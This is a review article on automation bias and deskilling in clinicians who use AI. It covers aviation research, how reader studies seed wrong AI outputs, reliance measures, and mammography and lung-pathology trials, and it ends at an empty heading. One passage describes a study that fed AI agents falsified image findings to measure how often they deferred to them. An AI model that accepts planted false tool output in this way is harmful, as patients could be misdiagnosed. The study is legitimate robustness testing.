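# Automation bias and loss of skill among clinicians who use AI

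## What automation bias and deskilling are, and how clinicians use AI

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Deskilling is a clinician's loss of a skill through reliance on a tool. Both matter in medicine because software now marks suspicious places on scans, prints a diagnosis at the top of an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) and answers doctors' questions in full sentences. Clinicians who use such software often perform better than those who do not, but they can also make mistakes that a clinician working alone would not.

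Suppose a radiologist screens mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with software that marks anything suspicious. The software fails to mark a small cancer in one image, and she clears the woman, though she would probably have noticed it without the software. Researchers have reproduced this error in experiments. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, though the studies behind this finding are small or not randomised.

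An endoscopist, a doctor who examines the bowel with a camera, may work for months with software that draws a box around each suspected polyp. When the software is off, she may then find fewer adenomas (precancerous growths) than she did before the clinic installed it, even if the software never made a mistake. In one before-and-after study, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before routine AI use and 22.4% after it.

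### The terms

The radiologist made an omission error, meaning she missed something because the system did not flag it. A commission error means acting on a wrong automated suggestion, as she would have done if the software had marked healthy tissue and she had ordered a biopsy because of the mark. The type of error depends on whether the software produced an output, not on whether the patient was ill. If a program labels a cancer "benign," a doctor who follows that label makes a commission error, even though the result is a missed cancer, because the label is an explicit suggestion.

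Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is demanding, and a doctor who rejects some of the advice can do worse than one who always follows it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who always follows it also gets 90 right. A more sceptical doctor who catches four of the ten errors but rejects five of the ninety correct answers gets 89 right, because she rejected more correct answers than wrong ones.

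Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice, and it may be as common as over-reliance. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The model alone scored 92%. Some of the gap between the model and the physicians who used it may be due to under-reliance, and some may be due to how they phrased their questions.

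Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) distinguish two threats to clinicians' skills in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. They define deskilling as the loss of competence a clinician already has because she practises less. The other threat falls mostly on trainees, who lose the chance to build competence. Medical educators use the term "never-skilling" for failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. According to Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, the term appears alongside "mis-skilling" in a review of trainee supervision by Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. Mis-skilling means that trainees learn the AI's errors as knowledge.

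Automation bias can occur in a single decision. Experimenters can measure it by giving clinicians the same image with and without a wrong output and comparing their answers, and the effect should not carry over to the next case once the output is removed. Deskilling develops over many cases, as clinicians get less practice because the software handles part of the work, and no single case makes a measurable difference. The software's help also makes up for the lost skill while it is in use, so researchers can detect the loss only by testing clinicians unaided, ideally both before and after months of use. Few studies have done so. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment of AI risks, note that long-term evidence is scarce and that it is difficult to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

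Automation bias and deskilling may also reinforce each other, since a clinician with weaker skills is less able to recognize when an AI output is wrong. This is an inference, but it is the reason to study them together.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how flight crews behave when computers watch their instruments for them. They and their colleagues tested pilots of computerised airliner cockpits and, in *Automation Bias*, described the bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, crews use the computer's cue as a shortcut and stop looking for other information.

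*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the clearest early demonstration of automation bias. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight in which they tracked a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. It also gave six directives that the gauges or map contradicted. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were always accurate, so they could always work out the correct response.

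Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Yet they gave more correct responses over all 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong. A tool can therefore raise average performance while causing new errors that the average hides. The students relied on the aid even though they did not trust it completely. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

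Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" printed beside each directive affected either kind of error. Telling students that they must check every directive did not reliably help. Training that explained omission and commission errors cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The students were earning course credit and had nothing at stake if the simulated aircraft strayed. A parallel study found that the problem also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots, though it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

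Effort seems to partly explain automation bias. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels an AI had suggested. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra work, and also if they already viewed AI more favourably.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of a useful system "disuse", and they traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers who want to miss nothing set an alarm to go off easily. If the event is rare, most alarms are then false, and operators learn to ignore them. Cancer screening also looks for a rare event that designers don't want to miss. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship went off course and finally ran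 aground, whereas some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Worries about lost skill also arose earlier in aviation. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a study in which pilots who relied too much on cockpit automation could lose the thinking skills they needed in unexpected situations.

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) was the first systematic account of the subject in medicine. Goddard and her colleagues observed that research on clinical decision support (software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations) usually found better overall performance but often overlooked the new errors the software introduced. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), contains a fuller version of the review. She screened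 13,821 papers and kept 74, of which about thirty concerned healthcare and slightly fewer concerned aviation.

Only four of the 74 studies were similar enough to pool. Each compared clinicians who saw an erroneous computer output with clinicians who did not, and counted wrong decisions. Clinicians who saw the output made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) among those who did not. Weighting the studies by size and precision gives a pooled risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), meaning that seeing the erroneous output made a wrong decision 26% more likely.

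That figure applies only to cases in which the software erred, so it cannot show whether the software does more harm than good overall. Three of the four studies concerned ECGs. In the fourth, nurses looked for medication errors using either computer-generated or handwritten orders, which only loosely counts as receiving advice from software. The studies date from 1995 to 2009, before the image-reading systems and language models that clinicians use today. Still, all four found effects in the same direction, and the result did not depend on one outlier.

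Goddard thought it clearer to measure how often correct answers turned wrong after a clinician consulted the computer, because a clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have held that answer all along. Some studies recorded answers before and after the consultation, and she called changes from right to wrong negative consultations. In four studies, these made up between 6% and 11% of cases. In one of them, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, a net gain of 6 percentage points. None of these studies had a control group for these changes, so some may have happened because clinicians reconsidered a hard case, not because of the computer's advice.

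### How AI output reaches the clinician

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Most of the studies (88) covered diagnosis, while 26 covered treatment decisions, 20 covered screening and triage, and 11 covered paperwork such as notes and billing codes. Some studies covered more than one of these tasks.

The oldest form of AI assistance in imaging is computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks suspicious spots in an image or live video with a box or symbol and leaves the judgement to the clinician. Omission errors arise when the program fails to mark an abnormality and the clinician takes the missing mark as a sign that nothing is there. Other programs suggest a category or probability, such as a grade of suspicion for a mammogram or a percentage chance that a mole is malignant. This gives the clinician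 a definite answer to accept or dispute, and raises a concern about anchoring, in which the first value or opinion seen influences the final judgement.

AI's written output ranges from a one-line reading on an ECG printout or a warning that two drugs interact to a language model's paragraph on possible diagnoses and next steps. In documentation, the AI often drafts the whole text and a clinician signs it, an arrangement Strong and colleagues call "propose and verify".

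Before a clinician reads a case, triage software sorts patients or scans by urgency or selects which cases need a specialist's attention, as in programs that speed the transfer of stroke patients between hospitals. Clinicians may see the software's output only as the order of their worklist, so a case it ranks low can wait without anyone having decided that it should. Some systems issue a result without a specialist reading the image, such as a diabetes eye-screening program that Sánchez cites.

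The timing of the output also varies across these forms. The clinician may see the software's answer before looking at the case. The output can also appear during the reading, as it must in a colonoscopy, where boxes appear on the screen while the camera moves. Or the clinician can commit to an unaided reading, an interpretation made without seeing AI output, before consulting the software as a second reader. Only this last order leaves a record of the clinician's independent judgment.

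A wrong "all clear" may be the hardest output to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. It adds that people are least likely to notice errors from a usually reliable system when they are juggling several tasks and near the end of a shift. In screening, where well over 99 in 100 women have no cancer, an "all clear" is nearly always correct, so experience reinforces the reader's habit of accepting it.

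### The measures

Omission errors lower sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader correctly calls diseased. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening that Sánchez describes, readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next screening round. Dividing 6.4 by the total of 7.95 gives a sensitivity of 80.5%.

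Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader correctly calls healthy. In the same trial it was 98.5%, so of every 1,000 women without cancer, 985 were correctly cleared and 15 were wrongly flagged. Commission errors, in which a reader acts on a false mark from the AI, lower specificity. Sensitivity and specificity have to be read together, because a reader who called back every woman would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

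Radiologists rate how suspicious a mammogram looks on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Category 1 means nothing to report, and category 2 means a benign finding. Category 3 means probably benign, with at most a 2% chance of cancer, and usually leads to another image after about six months. Category 4 means suspicious and usually leads to a biopsy, and category 5 means that cancer is at least 95% likely. If a program's wrong suggestion moves a radiologist from category 3 to category 4, the woman will usually have a biopsy instead of another image in six months.

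The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. If she finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients, her ADR is 25%, however many she finds in each patient. The rate depends on both the patients and the doctor. In two randomised trials of CADe that Sánchez reports, the groups examined without AI had rates of 40.4% and 20.3%. A fall in one endoscopist's ADR can therefore mean that she has begun to overlook adenomas, or that fewer of her patients have them.

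## How studies with deliberate AI errors measure automation bias

Clinic records rarely show automation bias. If a radiologist clears a mammogram on which the software marked nothing, the record shows her decision but not the one she would have made alone. Researchers also cannot ethically give wrong advice to doctors who are treating patients. So they run reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose correct answers the researchers already know, and they make sure the AI is wrong on some of them.

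### Building the experiment

The true answers must come from better evidence than the readers will have. For a mammogram, researchers can use a biopsy result. For a frozen section, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines while the patient is still in surgery, they can use the final diagnosis, which pathologists make later from better-preserved tissue.

The researchers then choose which AI outputs will be wrong. A seeded error is a wrong output that they deliberately place in, or select for, the case set. They can write these errors themselves, as in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), where 12 of 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong BI-RADS category. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, used the same approach on AI agents instead of clinicians, reversing the true answers to yes-or-no questions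 about medical images. They note that this approach gives exact control over the kind and number of errors but makes the errors less realistic.

Researchers can instead run a real program and pick cases it got wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues did this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), using a program that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The program was right 86% of the time, but they picked the reviews so that it was wrong on 8 of the 16 each participant judged.

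The order of the cases also matters, because a reader who sees an obvious error in the first case will probably discount everything the AI suggests afterwards. Clinicians don't usually encounter errors this way in practice, so a study can open with cases the AI gets right to let readers build some trust in it before the first error.

Finally, the researchers compare answers given under wrong advice with unaided readings of the same cases. The cases must be the same because readers get hard cases wrong even without an AI. The simplest comparison uses two groups of readers, one with the AI and one without, but a difference in their answers may then reflect their skill. Another option is to have each reader answer, see the advice and answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance they reviewed used this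 sequence. It shows exactly which answers changed, but many clinical systems display their output from the start, so it doesn't match how they are used.

In a crossover study, each reader interprets every case twice, once with the AI and once without, so researchers can compare her performance under both conditions. If everyone read unaided first, any improvement in the second round might come from practice or from remembering the cases. Researchers therefore randomly assign half the readers to start with the AI and half to start without it, so that practice affects both conditions about equally. They also shuffle the case order and leave several weeks between rounds, called a washout period, to let readers forget the cases.

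Some of the changes from right to wrong in a crossover study are ordinary inconsistency, because a pathologist who reads the same slide twice, weeks apart, will sometimes give two different answers even without AI. Researchers could measure this inconsistency by adding a second unaided round, though this would take more of the participants' time. The answer-advice-answer sequence mostly avoids the problem.

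Researchers also have to check that readers saw the wrong output. Roy and his co-authors let their AI agents decide whether to call the tool that returned false findings. One model called it in only 8 of 15 cases and kept its correct answer in the other 7, where it never received the false finding. Its error rate was 20% if those 7 cases were counted as resisting the false finding and 37.5% if they were left out. A study in which clinicians must click to open the AI's result would have the same problem.

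### The measures

The most direct measure is a difference in accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong:

Effect of wrong advice = accuracy with wrong advice − unaided accuracy on the same cases

A negative result means the advice did harm. The figure is net, so it can be small even if many readers changed their answers, provided some changed for the better.

A second measure looks only at answers that were right to begin with:

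Share of correct answers lost = correct answers that became wrong after wrong advice ÷ all correct answers that met wrong advice

Roy and colleagues call this the commission-error rate, though the term usually also covers readers who would have made the same mistake alone. Goddard also counted changes from right to wrong, which she called negative consultations, but she divided by all cases, including those with correct advice.

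Schemmer and colleagues added a matching measure for correct advice, and the two together describe how appropriately a person relies on an AI:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that the reader corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers that the reader kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

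RSR is 1 minus the share of correct answers lost. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on each. They exclude cases where the reader and the AI initially gave the same answer. Plain agreement with the AI includes those cases, so it counts a reader who independently made the same mistake as the AI as having been misled by it.

In the hotel-review experiment, 100 online participants received advice without explanations. Their RSR was 72%, meaning they usually kept a correct answer when the program was wrong. But their RAIR was only 30%, so when their own answer was wrong and the program's was right, they usually didn't switch. A study that reported only RSR would have missed this larger problem.

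A change to a system can also raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations without examples, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation. A single score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score by 2 to 4 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

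Schemmer and colleagues also define reliance on an AI as appropriate only if people are more accurate with it than either they or the AI would be alone. Raees and Papangelis found no consensus among researchers on which measures to use, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

### The PulmoFoundation trial

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a crossover trial that shows how much the choice of measure matters. The trial tested PulmoFoundation, an AI model that classifies digitised slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists at one Chinese hospital each read 658 cases twice, once with the model's diagnosis beside the slide and once without it, with a four-week gap between rounds. Their tasks included deciding whether a tumour had started in the lung or spread there from another organ.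 Half of the pathologists, chosen at random, had the AI in the first round.

The trial produced 5,264 pairs of readings. The pathologists were right in 83.2% of cases without the AI and 91.7% with it. Memory of the cases does not seem to explain the gain, since a comparison using only the first round gave a similar result.

Guo and colleagues used the model's own mistakes instead of seeding errors. The displayed diagnosis was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). All eight pathologists read every case, so these readings came from only 15 cases.

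In 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one. But in 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so the 77.5% overstates how often pathologists gave in to it. They changed from a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 10% of the 120.

The paired readings also provide the other measures if the unaided reading is treated as the first answer, although half the pathologists did the unaided reading second.

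| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the wrong diagnosis | 93 ÷ 120 | 77.5% |
| Change from right to wrong, as a share of all readings with wrong advice | 12 ÷ 120 | 10% |
| Effect of wrong advice on accuracy | 26 ÷ 120 minus 34 ÷ 120 | −6.7 points |
| Share of correct answers lost | 12 ÷ 34 | 35% |
| Relative self-reliance | 22 ÷ 34 | 65% |
| Relative AI reliance | 473 ÷ 797 | 59% |

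Accuracy fell by less than 10 points because four wrong diagnoses became right despite the wrong advice. The 35% is much higher than the 10% because it covers only the 34 of 120 readings in which the pathologists had been right without the AI and so could change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. It is the relevant figure for how easily a wrong output can overturn a correct judgement, although it is based on only 34 readings.

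Ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of those 12 changes. Pathologists also went from right to wrong 20 times when the model's diagnosis was correct, including nine times on easy cases, where they almost never erred. Those 20 changes were only about 0.5% of the readings in which both the model and the unaided pathologist were right, so inconsistency is unlikely to explain most of the 12. But inconsistency is likely to be more common on hard cases, where a correct unaided answer may have been partly a guess.

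The 10% figure could also leave out some harm. A wrong output that confirms a pathologist's own mistake may make her less likely to order another stain or ask a colleague, and comparing final diagnoses cannot detect this.

The pathologists lost far more accuracy by ignoring the model when it was right. In 797 readings, their unaided diagnosis was wrong and the model's was correct, and in 324 of these they were still wrong with the AI. The model alone was right on 97.7% of cases and the pathologists with AI on 91.7%, so they did not pass Schemmer's test. This comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because it was trained partly on slides from the same hospital.

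Guo and colleagues write that the pathologists did not know the study's hypotheses, which is hard to reconcile with six of the eight being co-authors of the paper. Familiarity with the model may have made those six more trusting or more careful, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a source of hypotheses that other studies must test. That seems right for the size of automation bias in a clinic, but too harsh for whether wrong outputs cause errors at all, since a randomised comparison on identical cases is good evidence of that. Claims about how the laboratory distorts the size of the effect rest mostly on reasoning, and some distortions increase the measured effect while others reduce it.

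Deliberate errors in these studies are far more common than real ones. The AI was wrong on 30% of cases in the mammography experiment and 50% in the hotel-review experiment, against 2.3% in the PulmoFoundation trial. Readers who often see errors learn to check, so these studies probably understate how often a clinician would accept any one error from a usually reliable system. But estimates of harm to patients based on these studies' average accuracy would be too high. If a wrong output turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one 10% of the time, an AI that errs in 2.3% of cases causes about 2 such changes per 1,000 readings, and one that errs in 30% causes 30.

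Reader studies also tend to have a much higher proportion of diseased cases than a screening clinic, because researchers need enough cancers to measure sensitivity. A radiologist who expects many cancers will look harder and catch more of what the software missed, so the study understates omission errors. She may also be more likely to believe a false mark, which would make the study overstate commission errors. A study can also contain less disease than practice. The PulmoFoundation trial's frozen-section task used only sections on which the original pathologist had expressed doubt. Of its 99 cases, 46 were malignant, compared with 240 of 271 consecutive frozen-section patients at the same hospital.

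Simulated AI can make automation bias look smaller or larger than it would be with a real model. An invented error may be implausible, such as a "malignant" label on plainly normal tissue, and readers will reject it more easily than a real model's error. But researchers can also place invented errors on cases that readers would usually get right, so more readers can be misled into a wrong answer.

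With no patient at stake, readers may put in less effort and accept more advice than they would at work, which would inflate the estimate. They also lack some of the usual safeguards. For example, Guo's pathologists worked only from slides with the standard stain, but in practice they could have ordered further tests. The estimate could also be too low, because these pathologists had no time limit on any case and people who know they are being studied may take more care, while a tired doctor with a full worklist has neither advantage.

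Having few readers makes the estimate imprecise but does not bias it in a particular direction. Even if the 34 correct readings for which the AI gave wrong advice were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share that became incorrect would run from about 21% to 52%. The readings came from at most 15 cases and eight people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A model's real errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the PulmoFoundation trial, 13 of the 15 cases that the model got wrong were among the third that the pathologists found hardest without it. Readers make many of the same mistakes on their own in such cases, which raises their raw agreement with the AI. The measured fall in accuracy is smaller because they have few correct answers to lose, though they may abandon a larger share of those answers because people are less sure of themselves on hard cases. An experiment that places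 errors on easier cases will therefore usually show a larger fall in accuracy than a real model's mistakes would cause in the same readers.

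## Wrong prompts in mammography

Experiments on wrong software output in mammography began more than twenty years ago, with the first computer-aided detection programs. The US Food and Drug Administration approved one of them, the ImageChecker, in 1998. According to its labelling, using the program as directed did not increase the chance of missing a lesion.

### Cancers that the older software left unmarked

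In a British trial of the ImageChecker, 50 film readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read 180 cases twice, once with the program's marks and once without. The marks made no significant difference to average sensitivity or specificity. But the program had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The set included 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed. It had marked only the wrong places on 11 of those 20 and nothing on the other nine.

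Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's output. They knew the program as a sensitive tool, and the researchers did not warn them that it would do much worse on this set. On average they recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% when readers used the software in the trial. The researchers then added an unplanned comparison to find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see. They gave the same cases, without any marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

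| Cases | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers where it marked only other places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers where it marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases (30) | 90% | 86% |

All 20 readers who had the software missed the same two cancers, which it had not marked. Of the 19 readers without it, six recalled one of the cancers and four recalled the other.

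Because the second study was an afterthought, the researchers could not assign readers to the two conditions at random. The readers without the software recalled more women of every kind, including healthy women and those whose cancers the program had marked, so they may have been more willing to recall women in general. That could account for part of the gap on the unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, since the gap was 25 percentage points on those cancers and 9 points on the marked ones. The readers without the software were not obviously the stronger group, as only six of the 19 were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 who had the software. Experienced readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the films. When those six are excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

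Patient Care reported an older study of computer-aided detection with a similar but smaller effect. Doctors identified 37.4% of the cancers that the software did not mark when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. For the cancers it did mark, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or they may see something ambiguous and take the missing mark as a sign that it is harmless. In the second case, they are using the program to diagnose, though its makers designed it only to detect. The researchers' reanalysis of the trial supports the idea that missing marks reassure readers. Readers who were unsure about a normal mammogram without the software tended to move closer to "no recall" when they read it with the software. This reassurance helps when the mammogram is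 normal but would do harm if the woman had cancer.

Some readers did not notice how badly the program was doing. Only ten of the 20 returned the researchers' questionnaire. Four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, when it had missed about twice as many. Five thought its marks had become more useful because fewer were distracting.

### Who gained and who lost

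The trial found no significant effect on average, which could mean that readers ignored the marks or that gains and losses cancelled out. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to find out which. They scored each reader's skill as her sensitivity plus her specificity minus 1 when she read without the software. A perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who recalls women at random scores 0. They scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then estimated how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty with and without the marks, and took the difference as the software's effect.

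With the software, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). Without the software, those six had recalled about 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for the others, so the drop was larger than their original advantage.

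The program tended to miss the cancers that people missed. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones. Skilled readers who could have caught a difficult cancer without the program therefore usually saw no mark on it. The missing mark made less difference to less skilled readers who would have missed the cancer anyway.

This analysis was exploratory, and the large loss comes from only six people and 15 cancers. The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the software seemed to help or hurt. Some of the six highest scorers will also have scored well partly by luck, so their results would probably have dropped on a second reading with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity. But the six found more of the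 difficult cancers unaided than other readers did, and the drop appeared in those cancers. The finding that the software's marks can help some readers and harm others seems sound, but the 14.5-point loss may be an overestimate.

In American practice, Fenton and colleagues (2007) found that overall accuracy was lower with computer-aided detection (0.871) than without it (0.919), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Roy and colleagues cite these figures. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no gain in accuracy from computer-aided detection. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane recalls that studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the benefit that clinics had assumed.

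A program can also change how people search before it displays anything. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection?*, asked volunteers who were not radiologists to look for clusters of tiny specks in synthetic images while a camera tracked their eyes. When the volunteers knew that marks would follow, they looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when they searched alone, though they did not miss significantly more of the targets that the software left unmarked. The experiment is good evidence that people search less thoroughly at first when they expect marks, but weak evidence that they miss more targets as a result.

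### Wrong categories from a simulated AI

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a more explicit kind of advice, a suggested BI-RADS category. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The interface could also show a heat map over the image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

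| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists typically rated two or three correctly, while very experienced radiologists rated five or six correctly.

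The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines any harm from wrong advice with any help from correct advice, and it compares different mammograms. The experiment can't separate these effects because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so there was no unaided arm. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of the mammograms in each group correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard, and the radiologists would have rated only 30% of them correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 10 points.

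Still, difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested a category higher than the true one. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Hard images would produce errors in both directions, so it would be a coincidence if the errors matched the system's suggestions so often. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* adds that the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings, which may be why they deferred to the system more easily.

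The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, and their accuracy differed widely when the suggestions were wrong. Experience therefore seems to have mattered mainly when the system erred. But without unaided readings, it is impossible to tell whether the very experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions or better at rating those 12 mammograms. The very experienced group also included only five radiologists.

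A newer experiment did include an unaided round. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and his colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and then, at least a month later, with AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, a plausible error. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36%). Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time after wrong suggestions, though some of those ratings may not have matched the suggestion. The newer figure is also only a rough guide to how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work, because the experiment had six readers and half the cases were malignant.

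### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham had ten readers from the English breast screening service read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the group recorded where they looked. The system gives each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100, and readers saw a mark wherever the score was 10 or more.

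The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. That means the median reader recalled ten of the 14 women when reading alone and only five or six with the AI. On the 14 false alarms, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers wrongly recalled fewer healthy women with the AI, even though it had marked all 14 mammograms.

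Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Because everyone read unaided first, readers could have just become more cautious about recalling anyone, but the eye-tracking results make this less likely. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that readers' gaze changed only when the AI's output was wrong. Memory of the cases does not explain the loss either, since remembering a suspicious image should have helped the second time.

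The eye tracker recorded fixations, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Adnan Taib, the first author, takes the lower fixation rate as a sign of reduced search effort and the shorter fixations as a sign of quicker, more superficial checking.

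These differences are statistically significant but small. A drop of 0.03 fixations per second is about one fewer pause every half minute, which seems too little to explain why the median reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it, the second explanation Alberdi and colleagues gave. The average could also hide a large change in a few readings. A direct test would be to count how many of the lost cancers readers had looked at.

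In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were more accurate with AI, even though their gaze covered less of the breast. The researchers had not weighted the cases toward the AI's mistakes. When the AI's marks are usually right, a reader can safely spend more time on the marked places, but the same habit can make her miss a cancer that has no mark.

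Reading time also rose with the number of marks. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. Some of that difference may come from the images, since complicated ones get more marks and take longer to read regardless.

The study was a pilot with one company's software. The readers had little experience of working with AI, and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. They did not learn to discount it, although they may not have known how often it was wrong.

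### Why a missing mark may do more harm than a false one

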